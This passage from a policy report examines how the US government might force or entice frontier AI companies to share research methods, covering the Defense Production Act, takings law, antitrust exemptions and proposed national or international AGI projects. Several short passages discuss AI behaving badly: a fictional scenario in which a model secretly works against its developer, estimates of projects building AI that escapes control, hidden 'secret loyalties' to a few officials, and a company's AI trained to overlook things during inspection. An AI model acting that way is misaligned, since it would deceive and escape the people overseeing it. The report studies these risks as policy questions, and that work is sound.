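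Most of the Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. That date comes from a draft of the stopgap funding law, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to The National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The Act also lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. The section on voluntary agreements has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

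In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend the Act until 2031. The bill would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This limit might not restrain a president much, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves and dozens are already in force.

### Giving one company's secrets to another

Federal law limits when officials can share trade secrets they obtain. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who reveals one without legal authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. Under the Defense Production Act, a company can ask officials to keep its information confidential, and they must do so unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence.

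That exception is probably the closest current law comes to letting the government share one AI company's methods with another. A president who used it would still be subject to the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation".

The Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety data, which it had to give to the Environmental Protection Agency to sell pesticides. The agency could use the data when it considered a competitor's product, and publish some of the data. The court held that trade secrets are property, and that their owner loses that property once others are free to use the secrets.

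Monsanto's right to compensation depended on the law in force when it submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so Monsanto could claim compensation for data from those years. From October 1978 companies had notice under the law that competitors might benefit from their data. Monsanto kept submitting data in return for permission to sell its products, so the court found no taking of that later data.

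Congress might therefore reduce what the government would have to pay by announcing in advance that any company that trained a frontier model would have to share its methods. But advance notice would weaken companies' incentive to do research.

Later cases make it less certain that a warning would be enough. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take part of a raisin crop as a condition of letting farmers sell the rest. The Court distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides, which companies need a permit to sell. The government would presumably argue that AI models are dangerous in the same way as pesticides, and AI companies would argue that the raisin ruling applies to them instead.

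Compensation could be very expensive. The government normally owes an owner the market value of what it takes, regardless of how useful the property is to the government. OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion, about 28 times the $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for all Defense Production Act work in fiscal year 2027. If a tenth of that valuation came from unpublished methods, giving them to competitors could cost the government about $85 billion. The company would struggle to prove such a figure, because investors do not price each secret separately.

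The court also decided that Monsanto could not block the use of its data as long as it could sue for payment afterwards. This would help a government that wanted to act quickly. If Congress had authorised the sharing, an AI company would probably have to hand over its methods first and then argue about payment for years. Without that authorisation, the company could ask a judge to stop the transfer, as the steel companies did.

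### How the pesticide law sets a price

The law in the Monsanto case shows how the government can make a company share valuable data with its competitors without setting the price itself. A company that registers a new pesticide ingredient has ten years of exclusive use of its data. After that, competitors can rely on the data, but until the data are 15 years old, they must offer to pay for them. If the companies cannot agree on an amount, an arbitrator sets it. The original company loses its right to payment if it refuses to take part in the arbitration.

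In an early dispute between two chemical companies, Stauffer and PPG, the arbitrators made PPG pay half of Stauffer's proven testing costs, or about $1.5 million, plus a royalty on PPG's sales over roughly the next ten years. The arbitrators could reasonably start from the cost of laboratory tests. An AI method might come from one researcher's good idea after hundreds of failed experiments, so its cost would be a poor guide to its value.

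The competitor usually does not need to see the pesticide data. It cites the earlier tests in its application, and the agency relies on them. This could work for AI safety tests, for example if officials accepted one company's evaluation of a safeguard that several others used. It would not work for training methods, which are useless to competitors who cannot see them. An exclusive period of ten years would also outlast an intelligence explosion. Ten weeks might be more realistic, but the method might be worth very little by then.

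Congress lets the government and its contractors use any American patent without permission, and the owner can only sue for reasonable payment. No equivalent law covers trade secrets, which AI companies mostly rely on.

### Keeping the researchers

None of these laws would force researchers to stay in their jobs. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and American courts do not order people to carry out employment contracts. The Defense Production Act's priority power excludes contracts of employment. Officials could therefore order Anthropic to do a piece of work, but the employees who knew how to do it could resign.

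Congress could in theory conscript AI researchers, since the Supreme Court upheld military conscription in 1918. But the power to draft people ended in 1973, and reviving it for a few thousand well-paid engineers would be politically difficult. The government could more easily stop researchers from taking secrets abroad, because export-control law covers technical knowledge as well as goods. In some cases, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California counts as an export. If officials put AI methods under these controls, a pooled project might need licences for many of its own staff.

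### Pooling research by agreement

Companies that wanted to pool their research would have to comply with antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as price-fixing, but judge most under a "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's benefits against its harm to competition.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, including experiments, prototypes and exchanges of research information. Companies that notify the government of a venture also face smaller damages. If a competitor proved that the venture had cost it $1 billion, it could recover $1 billion instead of the usual three times its loss.

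Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the Act does not protect agreements to restrict output or divide up a market, so it might cover joint testing of AI models but not an agreement to pause development. Felstead writes about safety research, but the Act also covers capability research. Two AI companies could receive the same protection if they signed a contract to develop a training method together.

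A pool of all the leaders would be harder to defend. Guidelines that antitrust officials used until December 2024 treated a research venture as safe if at least three other independent projects could serve as close substitutes. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pooled their research, Meta and SpaceX would be the obvious American competitors left, and officials might doubt that either was a close substitute. The companies could argue that Chinese developers also count, because the Act tells courts to consider research capacity worldwide where appropriate.

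OpenAI's charter makes a promise of this kind. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, typically when that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that carrying out the promise could amount to an illegal agreement to restrict output. OpenAI might never have to carry it out, because the charter does not define which projects would qualify or who would estimate the odds.

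Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge, and that the bigger problem is companies being too cautious to try it. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, for example, they used models that were already public, possibly for this reason. Felstead suggests several remedies:

- amending the research Act to allow temporary pauses for specific dangers
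- creating an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks
- issuing new guidelines with an explicit safe harbour for safety research
- encouraging companies to ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance.

Guidelines would be quickest, but they would not stop private companies from suing, and a new administration could change them.

### The Banks–Schiff bill

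In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would create an exemption similar to the one for cyberattacks. Companies could exchange information, software, data and staff to deal with dangers that include theft by China and other hostile states, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI that escapes human control. The exemption would also cover AI that improves itself in a way that makes any of these dangers much more likely.

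The bill would also let companies agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first told the Justice Department what the danger was and what they planned to restrict. Companies could therefore adopt a common speed limit, like the one that makes the race much safer in Gan's model, without a government order. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop them, but would have to show that the delay would probably increase the overall risk.

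Companies could not use the exemption to pool capability research. Reducing a listed danger must be practically the only purpose of any exchange, and companies would have to prove this if someone sued them. A company that received information would also need internal controls to limit other uses of that information. If one company told another how it kept a model's reasoning readable, and the technique also improved the model's performance, the second company might struggle to show that it had used the technique only for safety.

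The bill's future was uncertain at the start of December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, NDTV Profit republished a syndicated report in which an unnamed source said the defence bill included the Banks–Schiff text. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate had been stuck since July, when a vote to begin debate failed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers still trying to add provisions to the final text. If the exemption is not law when the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

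Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that he would be "deeply suspicious" of any request for an exemption. He thought AI companies wanted barriers against new competitors, and called this "moat digging". Ferguson is not against all cooperation, since in 2024 he opposed withdrawing the old guidelines. His objection would apply more strongly to pooled capability research, because a start-up left out of the pool could fall too far behind to catch up.

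The voluntary-agreement section of the Defense Production Act already lets competitors work together on a defence need and cite their agreement as a defence if someone sues them under antitrust law. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Trump used this section in June 2026 so that munitions companies could tackle shortages together during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. A similar agreement could let AI companies pool capability research without a new law.

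Such an agreement might be slow to prepare, though. According to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*, the munitions plan took nine months, although the companies had an obvious customer and a war to supply. Officials who wanted to use an agreement during an intelligence explosion would need to draft it well before the explosion began. Even then, a company with a large lead could decline to join.

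### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the government's dealings with AI companies were mostly about finished models. Anthropic's Claude was already in use on classified systems when the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, objected to the company's limits on using it for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

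In February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic or declare it a "supply-chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might endanger military systems. He applied the label, and Anthropic challenged it in court. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* noted in July that Trump had still not used the Act against AI companies.

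The two threatened measures contradicted each other, because one would have treated Claude as too important to do without and the other as too dangerous to buy. Anthropic could also have challenged an order under the Act by arguing that a version of Claude without its restrictions was a product it did not sell. Even if the order had succeeded, the Pentagon would have received a less restricted model but no explanation of how to build the next one.

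The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Those engineers could pass on a good deal of tacit knowledge about using the model, but they would have had little reason to discuss how the company trained it.

The dispute also led company leaders to talk openly about nationalisation. According to Futurism, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had long thought AGI might be better as a government project, but that this did not look very likely on the current path.

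### Early access and the restriction on Fable 5

The executive order of June 2026 lets companies offer officials a model 30 days before release. It did not create a licensing system, but companies may have felt they had little choice about offering their models. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believed the government now expected early access and regular consultation. Axios found that officials had signalled approval to both OpenAI and Anthropic before the companies widely released their latest models, although the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision.

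Officials can learn a lot from testing a model before release, including whether it could help a novice make a weapon, but they may lack the staff to learn much more. Axios reported that the government's main AI testing centre had a budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought the centre needed $84 million a year to do the work the administration had assigned it. With a $15 million budget, the centre would struggle to understand a frontier company's research even if the company handed over all of it.

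The government went further with Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. In June Amazon warned officials that people might be able to get around its safeguards, and the government temporarily restricted access to the model under export-control law. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review reports that the government gave no public evidence, and that cloud providers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised the process.

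The restriction showed that officials could act against a frontier company quickly and without a new law, although it gave them no new information about how Anthropic trains its models. Export controls suit this purpose because the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and the law limits the company's right to challenge it in court. The government could threaten another restriction to make a company agree "voluntarily" to something else, including disclosing its research, and a company that depended on foreign customers might find it hard to refuse.

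### Equity stakes and the White House Accord

Trump said in June that he wanted to discuss the government taking stakes in AI companies so that the public could share in their profits. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a report that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, worth about $42.6 billion.

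A 5 per cent stake would not entitle the government to see OpenAI's methods. Shareholders can ask for some corporate records, but these do not normally include technical secrets. A board seat would give the government much better access, but a director has a duty to keep the company's secrets and could not lawfully pass them to Anthropic or Google. When the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, Intel announced that the stake came with no board seat or special right to information.

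On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The auditors may eventually see more of the companies' research than officials have. How much they see will depend on their contracts with the companies, which will choose and pay the auditors. For now, the government has only the companies' assurance that they will do this.

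| Government action in 2026 | What it obtained |
|---|---|
| Dispute with Anthropic | Continued use of Anthropic's models by at least one agency, but no known research secrets |
| June executive order | Access to models before release, when companies offer it |
| Restriction on Fable 5 | Temporary control over who could use the model |
| Talks on equity stakes | An offer of shares from OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Assurances about safety teams, auditors and internal controls |

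Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a House bill to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The bill would give officials a legal right to know whether an intelligence explosion had begun. Democrats will control both houses from January, but the bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

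### How China steers its companies

The Chinese government has less need than the American government to nationalise AI companies because it already has more ways to influence them. The Cairo Review lists Communist Party channels inside companies, cybersecurity reviews, rules on data, compulsory registration of models, government purchasing and control over access to state-funded compute. Officials can also press a company to work with a state-owned enterprise or join a national project. An American president would need a new law or a generous contract to do many of these things.

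China can probably get information out of a company more easily too. A 2017 law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company would have little chance of winning a trade-secret case against the central government. But none of the methods The Cairo Review describes is a general order to share research with competitors. The government instead encourages joint projects and open-source work, and many leading Chinese companies already publish their model weights.

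The Chinese government also has reasons not to take over its AI companies, which need skilled engineers, private customers and freedom to experiment. A takeover could put all three at risk. Official policy documents strongly emphasise attracting talented people and improving their pay. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing would probably seize a company only if milder pressure failed, for example because the company had become indispensable and refused to follow instructions, or because of a war over Taiwan.

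Chinese companies may find it easier to keep their researchers. In 2025, news reports said that DeepSeek's parent company had taken some employees' passports to stop them travelling abroad. An American company could not lawfully do that, but keeping someone in the country does not make them work hard or share good ideas. China can compel more cooperation than the United States can, but it still leaves most of its frontier research to competing private companies.

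## Proposed national and international AI projects

Proposals for national and international AI projects cover security, ownership and oversight at much greater length than how one company's methods would reach another company's researchers. Some would move the researchers to a single site. Others would share finished models, or use the supply of chips to get companies to join.

### Putting the researchers in one place

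Aschenbrenner's plan would bring in the companies' knowledge by moving their core researchers to one secure site, where they could explain methods that nobody had written down. Aschenbrenner did not say what the leading company would receive in return, or how the project would manage without researchers who refused to move.

For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, former special forces soldiers and constitutional lawyers. They concluded that the United States has no real lead to protect until it secures its AI companies. One former soldier thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a key part of a $2 billion data centre, and the centre's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. Most of the interviewees are anonymous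 and the published version has long redactions, so outsiders cannot check many of these claims.

Harris and Harris want the project to have strong security before it speeds up research. They think this requires new data centres, because teams studying existing ones had tentatively concluded that they could not meet the standard. A government that waited for this security might not pool the companies' methods for years, and an intelligence explosion could be over by then.

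Most of the specialists doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Harris and Harris therefore suggest a partnership in which the Department of Energy supervises and the companies do the research. Investors would receive profits from any models the project could sell securely. If the companies merged, the project could divide these profits according to the companies' market values at the time of the merger.

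Market value is a poor guide to what a company knows about AI, although it is easy to observe. Google's parent company would receive credit for its advertising business, while a small company with one important method might get very little. The formula would also pay a company the same amount whether or not it disclosed its best work. The wartime rubber agreements had the same fault.

Officials and researchers told Harris and Harris that companies' policy teams filter what the government hears. The project would let officials talk directly to researchers, who would have legal protection and a duty to report problems. Officials could then learn much more about what each company knew, but this would not by itself give the information to other companies.

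Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* considers what should happen once the government has taken direct control. It recommends seven features:

- fast reporting of dangerous capabilities, with protection for staff who raise concerns
- rules for pausing training in an emergency
- a board of technical experts with legal power to block training or internal use of a model
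- internal auditors, and a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe
- a division that tracks foreign AI projects and prepares for diplomatic crises
- research on ways to verify international agreements
- limits on how far AI systems may automate the project's own research.

Any technical employee could halt a training run, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before each major stage, staff would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that it was safe to begin. A single project could follow these rules without losing ground to a less cautious American company, although a foreign competitor might still catch up.

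These features deal with information already inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions that the project might have drafted in most of the companies' employees, but does not explain how. Without a new conscription law, the government would have to persuade them to join.

### Sharing models instead of methods

Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at the think tank Forethought, suggest that a central project could do only pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from a very large amount of data. Private companies would then adapt the project's models for particular uses and compete to sell them.

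In an online discussion of the idea, Davidson added that the project should not be allowed to sell products or lobby politicians, and that more than five companies should compete to use its models. The companies could keep their methods for adapting the models secret, and customers could still choose between suppliers. Each company would benefit from the project's pre-training research without seeing how it worked.

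The project would still need good pre-training methods. Companies might sell theirs fairly cheaply, because the methods would be worth less to them once they could no longer do larger pre-training runs. Davidson does not say whether the project would buy these methods, hire the people who developed them or develop its own.

Keeping the project's role small could also be hard. Davidson would let the project do the extra training needed to produce AI research agents, which could be the most valuable systems in an intelligence explosion. Companies could still make large advances in the later stages of training, where models learn by trial and error, so some of the race would continue outside the project.

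In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and their companies share models. A joint partnership would train the largest models at a secure site. It could then sell access to them directly or send the weights to licensed companies, much as a central plant might enrich uranium and supply it to power stations.

The partnership would begin by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and training one frontier model. If this pilot went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps to nobody else. Companies outside the partnership could still train smaller models or build on its models. Belfield prefers this to nationalisation, which could cost trillions of dollars if the government paid market value and would face strong opposition if it paid less.

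Control over chips would change the bargaining between companies. In the earlier three-company example, the leader refused an equal share of 40 because it expected 60 on its own. If staying out meant getting no new chips, it might expect only 20 and accept the 40. Even after joining, it could keep its best methods to itself. Belfield expects the partners to tell each other when each training run will happen and how much compute and what data it will use, but does not say whether companies would have to reveal their algorithms.

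Allied governments would also worry about sharing. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States then shut them out of decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Belfield's partnership would also leave most decisions to the US government, although allies could withdraw their money or researchers, and the Netherlands could withdraw the machines needed to make advanced chips.

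Researchers might object to the security rules. Government-level security can mean intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms, which Belfield expects to hurt recruitment and slow research. Harris and Harris think many of the best researchers would put up with such conditions because they see the work as a calling. That may be true of people who want to build superintelligence but less true of those who joined a company because they trusted its leaders or its approach to safety.

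### Contracting the work to companies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. "Intelsat for AGI" would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Member countries would ban other frontier training unless the project approved it.

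The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that followed the project's rules would receive 10 per cent, and other investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could own shares but not vote.

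The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as which company to hire or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The second condition might matter more, because the United States could meet the first alone if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only voting shares. It would then have 52 of the 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds.

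The project would own the intellectual property it produced, including the models. The draft treaty does not cover methods that a contractor developed earlier. If Anthropic trained the project's model using a secret method it had developed the year before, the project would own the model, but Anthropic could argue that it still owned the method. If the project hired several companies, they would also have to agree on who owned their joint improvements, which Power Jets and Rover disputed.

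A company that did not win a contract would have little reason to contribute its research. It could buy shares in the project, but its return would be the same whether or not it shared its methods. Forethought describes the plan as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong.

Countries could also try to build advanced AI without the leading American companies. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of countries other than the United States and China. Members would pool their compute and data, and the partnership would get much of its expertise by persuading researchers to come home. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in such countries.

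But researchers become highly cited by publishing, so many of these people may not know the methods that companies now keep secret. The partnership would also start far behind in compute. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States had nearly 14 times as much AI compute as the other G7 countries combined in October 2025. They argue that new approaches and a focus on reliable systems could partly make up for this.

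### Combining companies in an emergency

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, the Chinese government gradually brings its best researchers into a group led by one company, where they share algorithms, data and compute. American officials prepare to use the Defense Production Act to give the leading company, OpenBrain, its rivals' data centres.

In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain discovers that its most advanced model has been working against it. The US government wants to slow down without letting China overtake it, so it decides to combine the American projects. The other companies' chief executives do not trust OpenBrain to run the combined project. After a week of negotiations, they agree to share the leadership and give the White House a veto over major decisions.

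A scenario can show how one event might lead to another and highlight problems that a more abstract plan leaves out. In this one, the rival executives want some control over the joint project, and payment might not be an adequate substitute. But a scenario cannot show how likely the events are or how long they would take. The negotiations here last a week, but that length is invented, and the real munitions agreement of 2026 took nine months.

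The American merger in *AI 2027* also clearly pools the companies' compute, but less clearly their methods. Researchers from several companies would have to learn each other's code and choose an approach, and some might distrust their new colleagues. The scenario covers this work only briefly, though it could take up much of the time the government hoped to gain.

| Design | Owner | Who contributes research | Who receives it | What the leading company gains | Rivalry that remains |
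|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Companies working closely with the government | Researchers who move to the site | Project staff | Not specified | Mainly with China |
| Gladstone AI's project | Public-private partnership | Partner companies | Project staff | A share of profits | Mainly with China |
| Project with seven safety features | Government | Company staff who join | Project staff | Not specified | With foreign projects |
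| Pre-training project | Not specified | Not specified | Companies receive models but not methods | Access to the same models as its rivals | Over products and later training |
| US-led allied partnership | Governments and companies | Partner companies | Unclear for methods; licensed companies may receive models | Chips and a chance to profit from the models | Over products and smaller models |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member countries and investors | Contracted companies | The project; unclear for other companies | A contract and larger training runs, if chosen | Over contracts, and with countries that stay out |
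| American merger in *AI 2027* | Companies, with a White House veto | The merged companies | The joint project | More compute, but only a share of control | Mainly with China |

Aschenbrenner's plan has the clearest way to transfer tacit knowledge, but it gives the leader no stated reward for sharing. Gladstone AI's plan and the two international ones offer rewards for joining, but the rewards don't depend on what a company reveals. The proposals for the pre-training project and the one with seven safety features do not explain how secrets would first be transferred.

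### Whether one project would be better than several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar examine whether the United States should merge its AGI projects or close all but the leading one. They think this would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They call the conclusion very uncertain, and Forethought labels the work a rough research note.

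A merger would remove most of the pressure on American companies to race each other. Davidson and Hadshar think that regulation could relieve some of this pressure, and that competition gives companies reasons to publish safety research and examine each other's systems. A critic in the online discussion replied that if regulators decided who could train which models, AI development would already be centralised. Davidson disagreed, because the regulators would not have a powerful model of their own.

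Combining the companies' compute would probably speed up American progress. This could make development safer, since a country with a longer lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous and still stay ahead. But a single project might be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. One commenter blamed slow progress in nuclear fusion on decades of funding for one type of reactor, while another thought researchers had lacked the necessary magnets, materials and computers. Nobody knows what the neglected designs would have achieved, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

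Some commenters would welcome slower progress because it would leave more time for safety research. Davidson was less keen on delays caused by bureaucracy, because bureaucracy could also make safety work slower and less competent.

China might respond by merging its own companies and trying harder to steal American research. Davidson and Hadshar add that politicians would probably justify an American merger as a way to beat China, which could make a later pause harder to defend. Harris and Harris also expect a national project to provoke China, but doubt that China could do much more than it is already doing. If Harris and Harris are right, a merger would harm the United States less than Davidson and Hadshar fear.

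The effect on security is also disputed. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from intelligence agencies, but it would be a more attractive target and might employ more people. In an example from the discussion, three companies with 100 employees each become one project with 1,000, because the government adds money and staff to beat China.

A critic replied with a hypothetical example in which a spy has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a single project's model and a 33 per cent chance at each of three separate companies. If the attempts on the companies are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70 per cent. The three companies would be safer overall only if the chance at each were below about 21 per cent. The example leaves out how much more a thief could take from a merged project. One author expected that the government could strongly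 protect between two and five projects.

The same critic compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If each project had an independent 5 per cent chance of building an AI that escaped control, the chance of at least one escape among five projects would be about 23 per cent. The critic thought defending against a hostile AI would be so much harder than attacking with one that a single escape could cause a disaster.

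Davidson answered that one careful company could also make all the others safer. It might find a reliable way to control advanced AI, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training methods were dangerous. The critic doubted that a company would share such a discovery, because it might have to give competitors valuable intellectual property. Davidson agreed this was an obstacle, but thought the company could still use its own AI to check other systems or show customers that its product was safer.

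This disagreement depends partly on whether companies can share safety findings without revealing how they build their models. If they cannot, having several projects look for a solution helps less, because the company that finds one may keep it secret. The chances of failure may also not be independent. Five companies using similar methods could all make the same mistake, so each extra company would add less risk than the urn suggests, but would also add less to the chance of finding a solution.

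### Concentration of power

Davidson and Hadshar are most concerned that a small group could use a single project to take permanent control. With no American rival, the project would not have to sell its best systems to keep customers. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to find a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency in an AI system to serve its developers or a few officials. The project would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be.

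A law could require the project to sell access, publish its safety tests and stay out of politics. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that such rules are easier to abandon than competition, because a company with rivals has to serve its customers to survive. They had not seen a plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

Several of the designs try to prevent this. Harris and Harris would require more than one person to approve major decisions, as with nuclear weapons, and would set up these checks before they were needed. Intelsat for AGI would put half of its compute outside the United States and give each founding government part of the encrypted model weights and a switch that could shut down the data centres. An American government determined to take over might still copy a model while it was running or disable the switches on its own territory.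 Hastings-Woodhouse excludes concentration of power from the scope of the seven safety features.

Harris and Harris argue that people who worry about concentrated power should worry most about China building superintelligence first, because its leader would face no democratic checks. Their argument supports protecting an American lead, but not necessarily through a merger, since the government could also secure several companies and leave them separate.

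Making companies share their secrets, instead of merging them, would reduce the leader's advantage without giving one organisation control of all the best models. For similar reasons, Davidson and Hadshar suggest requiring a leading company to sell its rivals the weights of somewhat less advanced models.

Davidson and Hadshar list several ways they could be wrong. The government might be unable to secure more than one project or regulate a race between companies, and China might lack the chips to respond to a merger. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10 per cent, and acknowledge that many people think it is higher. Those people might accept more concentrated power in return for fewer attempts to build AGI.

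They think how well a project is run probably matters more than how many projects there are. In a later reply, one of them had become more worried about racing, but still thought two projects would probably be better than either one or six.

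## Ways to make companies disclose and keep them working

A company ordered to share its methods could disclose them late, leave out important details, or put less effort into research that its rivals would also receive. Its secrets could leak, security rules could slow everyone's work, and its researchers could resign. Tools exist to counter each of these problems, but some take so long to set up that the methods could be obsolete by then.

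| Problem | Tools against it | How soon they could work |
|---|---|---|
| Late or empty disclosure | Inspectors; a test in which another team reproduces the result | Weeks, if inspectors are already in place |
| Less effort because rivals benefit | Royalties, prizes, buyouts, exchanged shares, a period of exclusive use | Months to agree, then quickly |
| Leaks | A neutral body, small review teams, sharing older models first | Months to set up |
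| Security rules that slow work | Early clearances; leaving teams at their own companies | Only if prepared in advance |
| Departing staff | Bonuses, stable teams, written limits on how the government uses their work | Weeks |

### Inspecting code and experiment records

Inspectors could compare a company's written account of its methods with the code it used in its latest large training run and the records of the experiments before it. They would have a good chance of finding any step in the code that the account left out.

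Some companies already let outsiders in to look for dangers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed its stated practices. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made them one of five principles for a law on frontier AI.

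Anthropic acted on the September proposal in just over a month. On 15 October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. But it did not give METR access to its models' architecture. METR can probably study most dangers without this, but an inspector confirming that Anthropic had disclosed its methods would need to see the architecture.

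In November, OpenAI signed agreements offering four assessors source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that these are short pilots, and that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat or talk to whomever they like. One of them, Apollo Research, can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes full access expensive and annoying. Inspectors with legal powers could demand more, but the company would have the same reasons to resist.

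Inspectors could also miss records they did not know existed. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. OpenAI had invited these investigators, so a company that resented an inspection might be even slower. Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that a government institute may get little from companies if it doesn't know what to request. Inspectors who had worked at a company for a year would know much better what records it kept, which is a strong reason to send them before an intelligence explosion begins.

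Asking employees is a poor substitute for looking at the records. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's models provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of the sample and partly because METR's earlier research had found it hard to get accurate answers to such questions. Even honest employees might misjudge how much a secret method helped.

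A determined company could still test a new method on rented chips that inspectors didn't know about, or keep it out of large training runs until after a reporting date. Inspectors would also struggle to find tacit knowledge in files. Once AI agents do most of the research, much more of it will be written down, but no human team could read it all. Inspectors would need their own AI to search the records, preferably not a model from the company under inspection, which could have trained it to overlook things.

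### Asking another team to reproduce the result

Even if a disclosure matches the company's code, a rival may not be able to use it. Officials could test this by giving the disclosure to an independent team, which would try to reproduce the company's claimed improvement.

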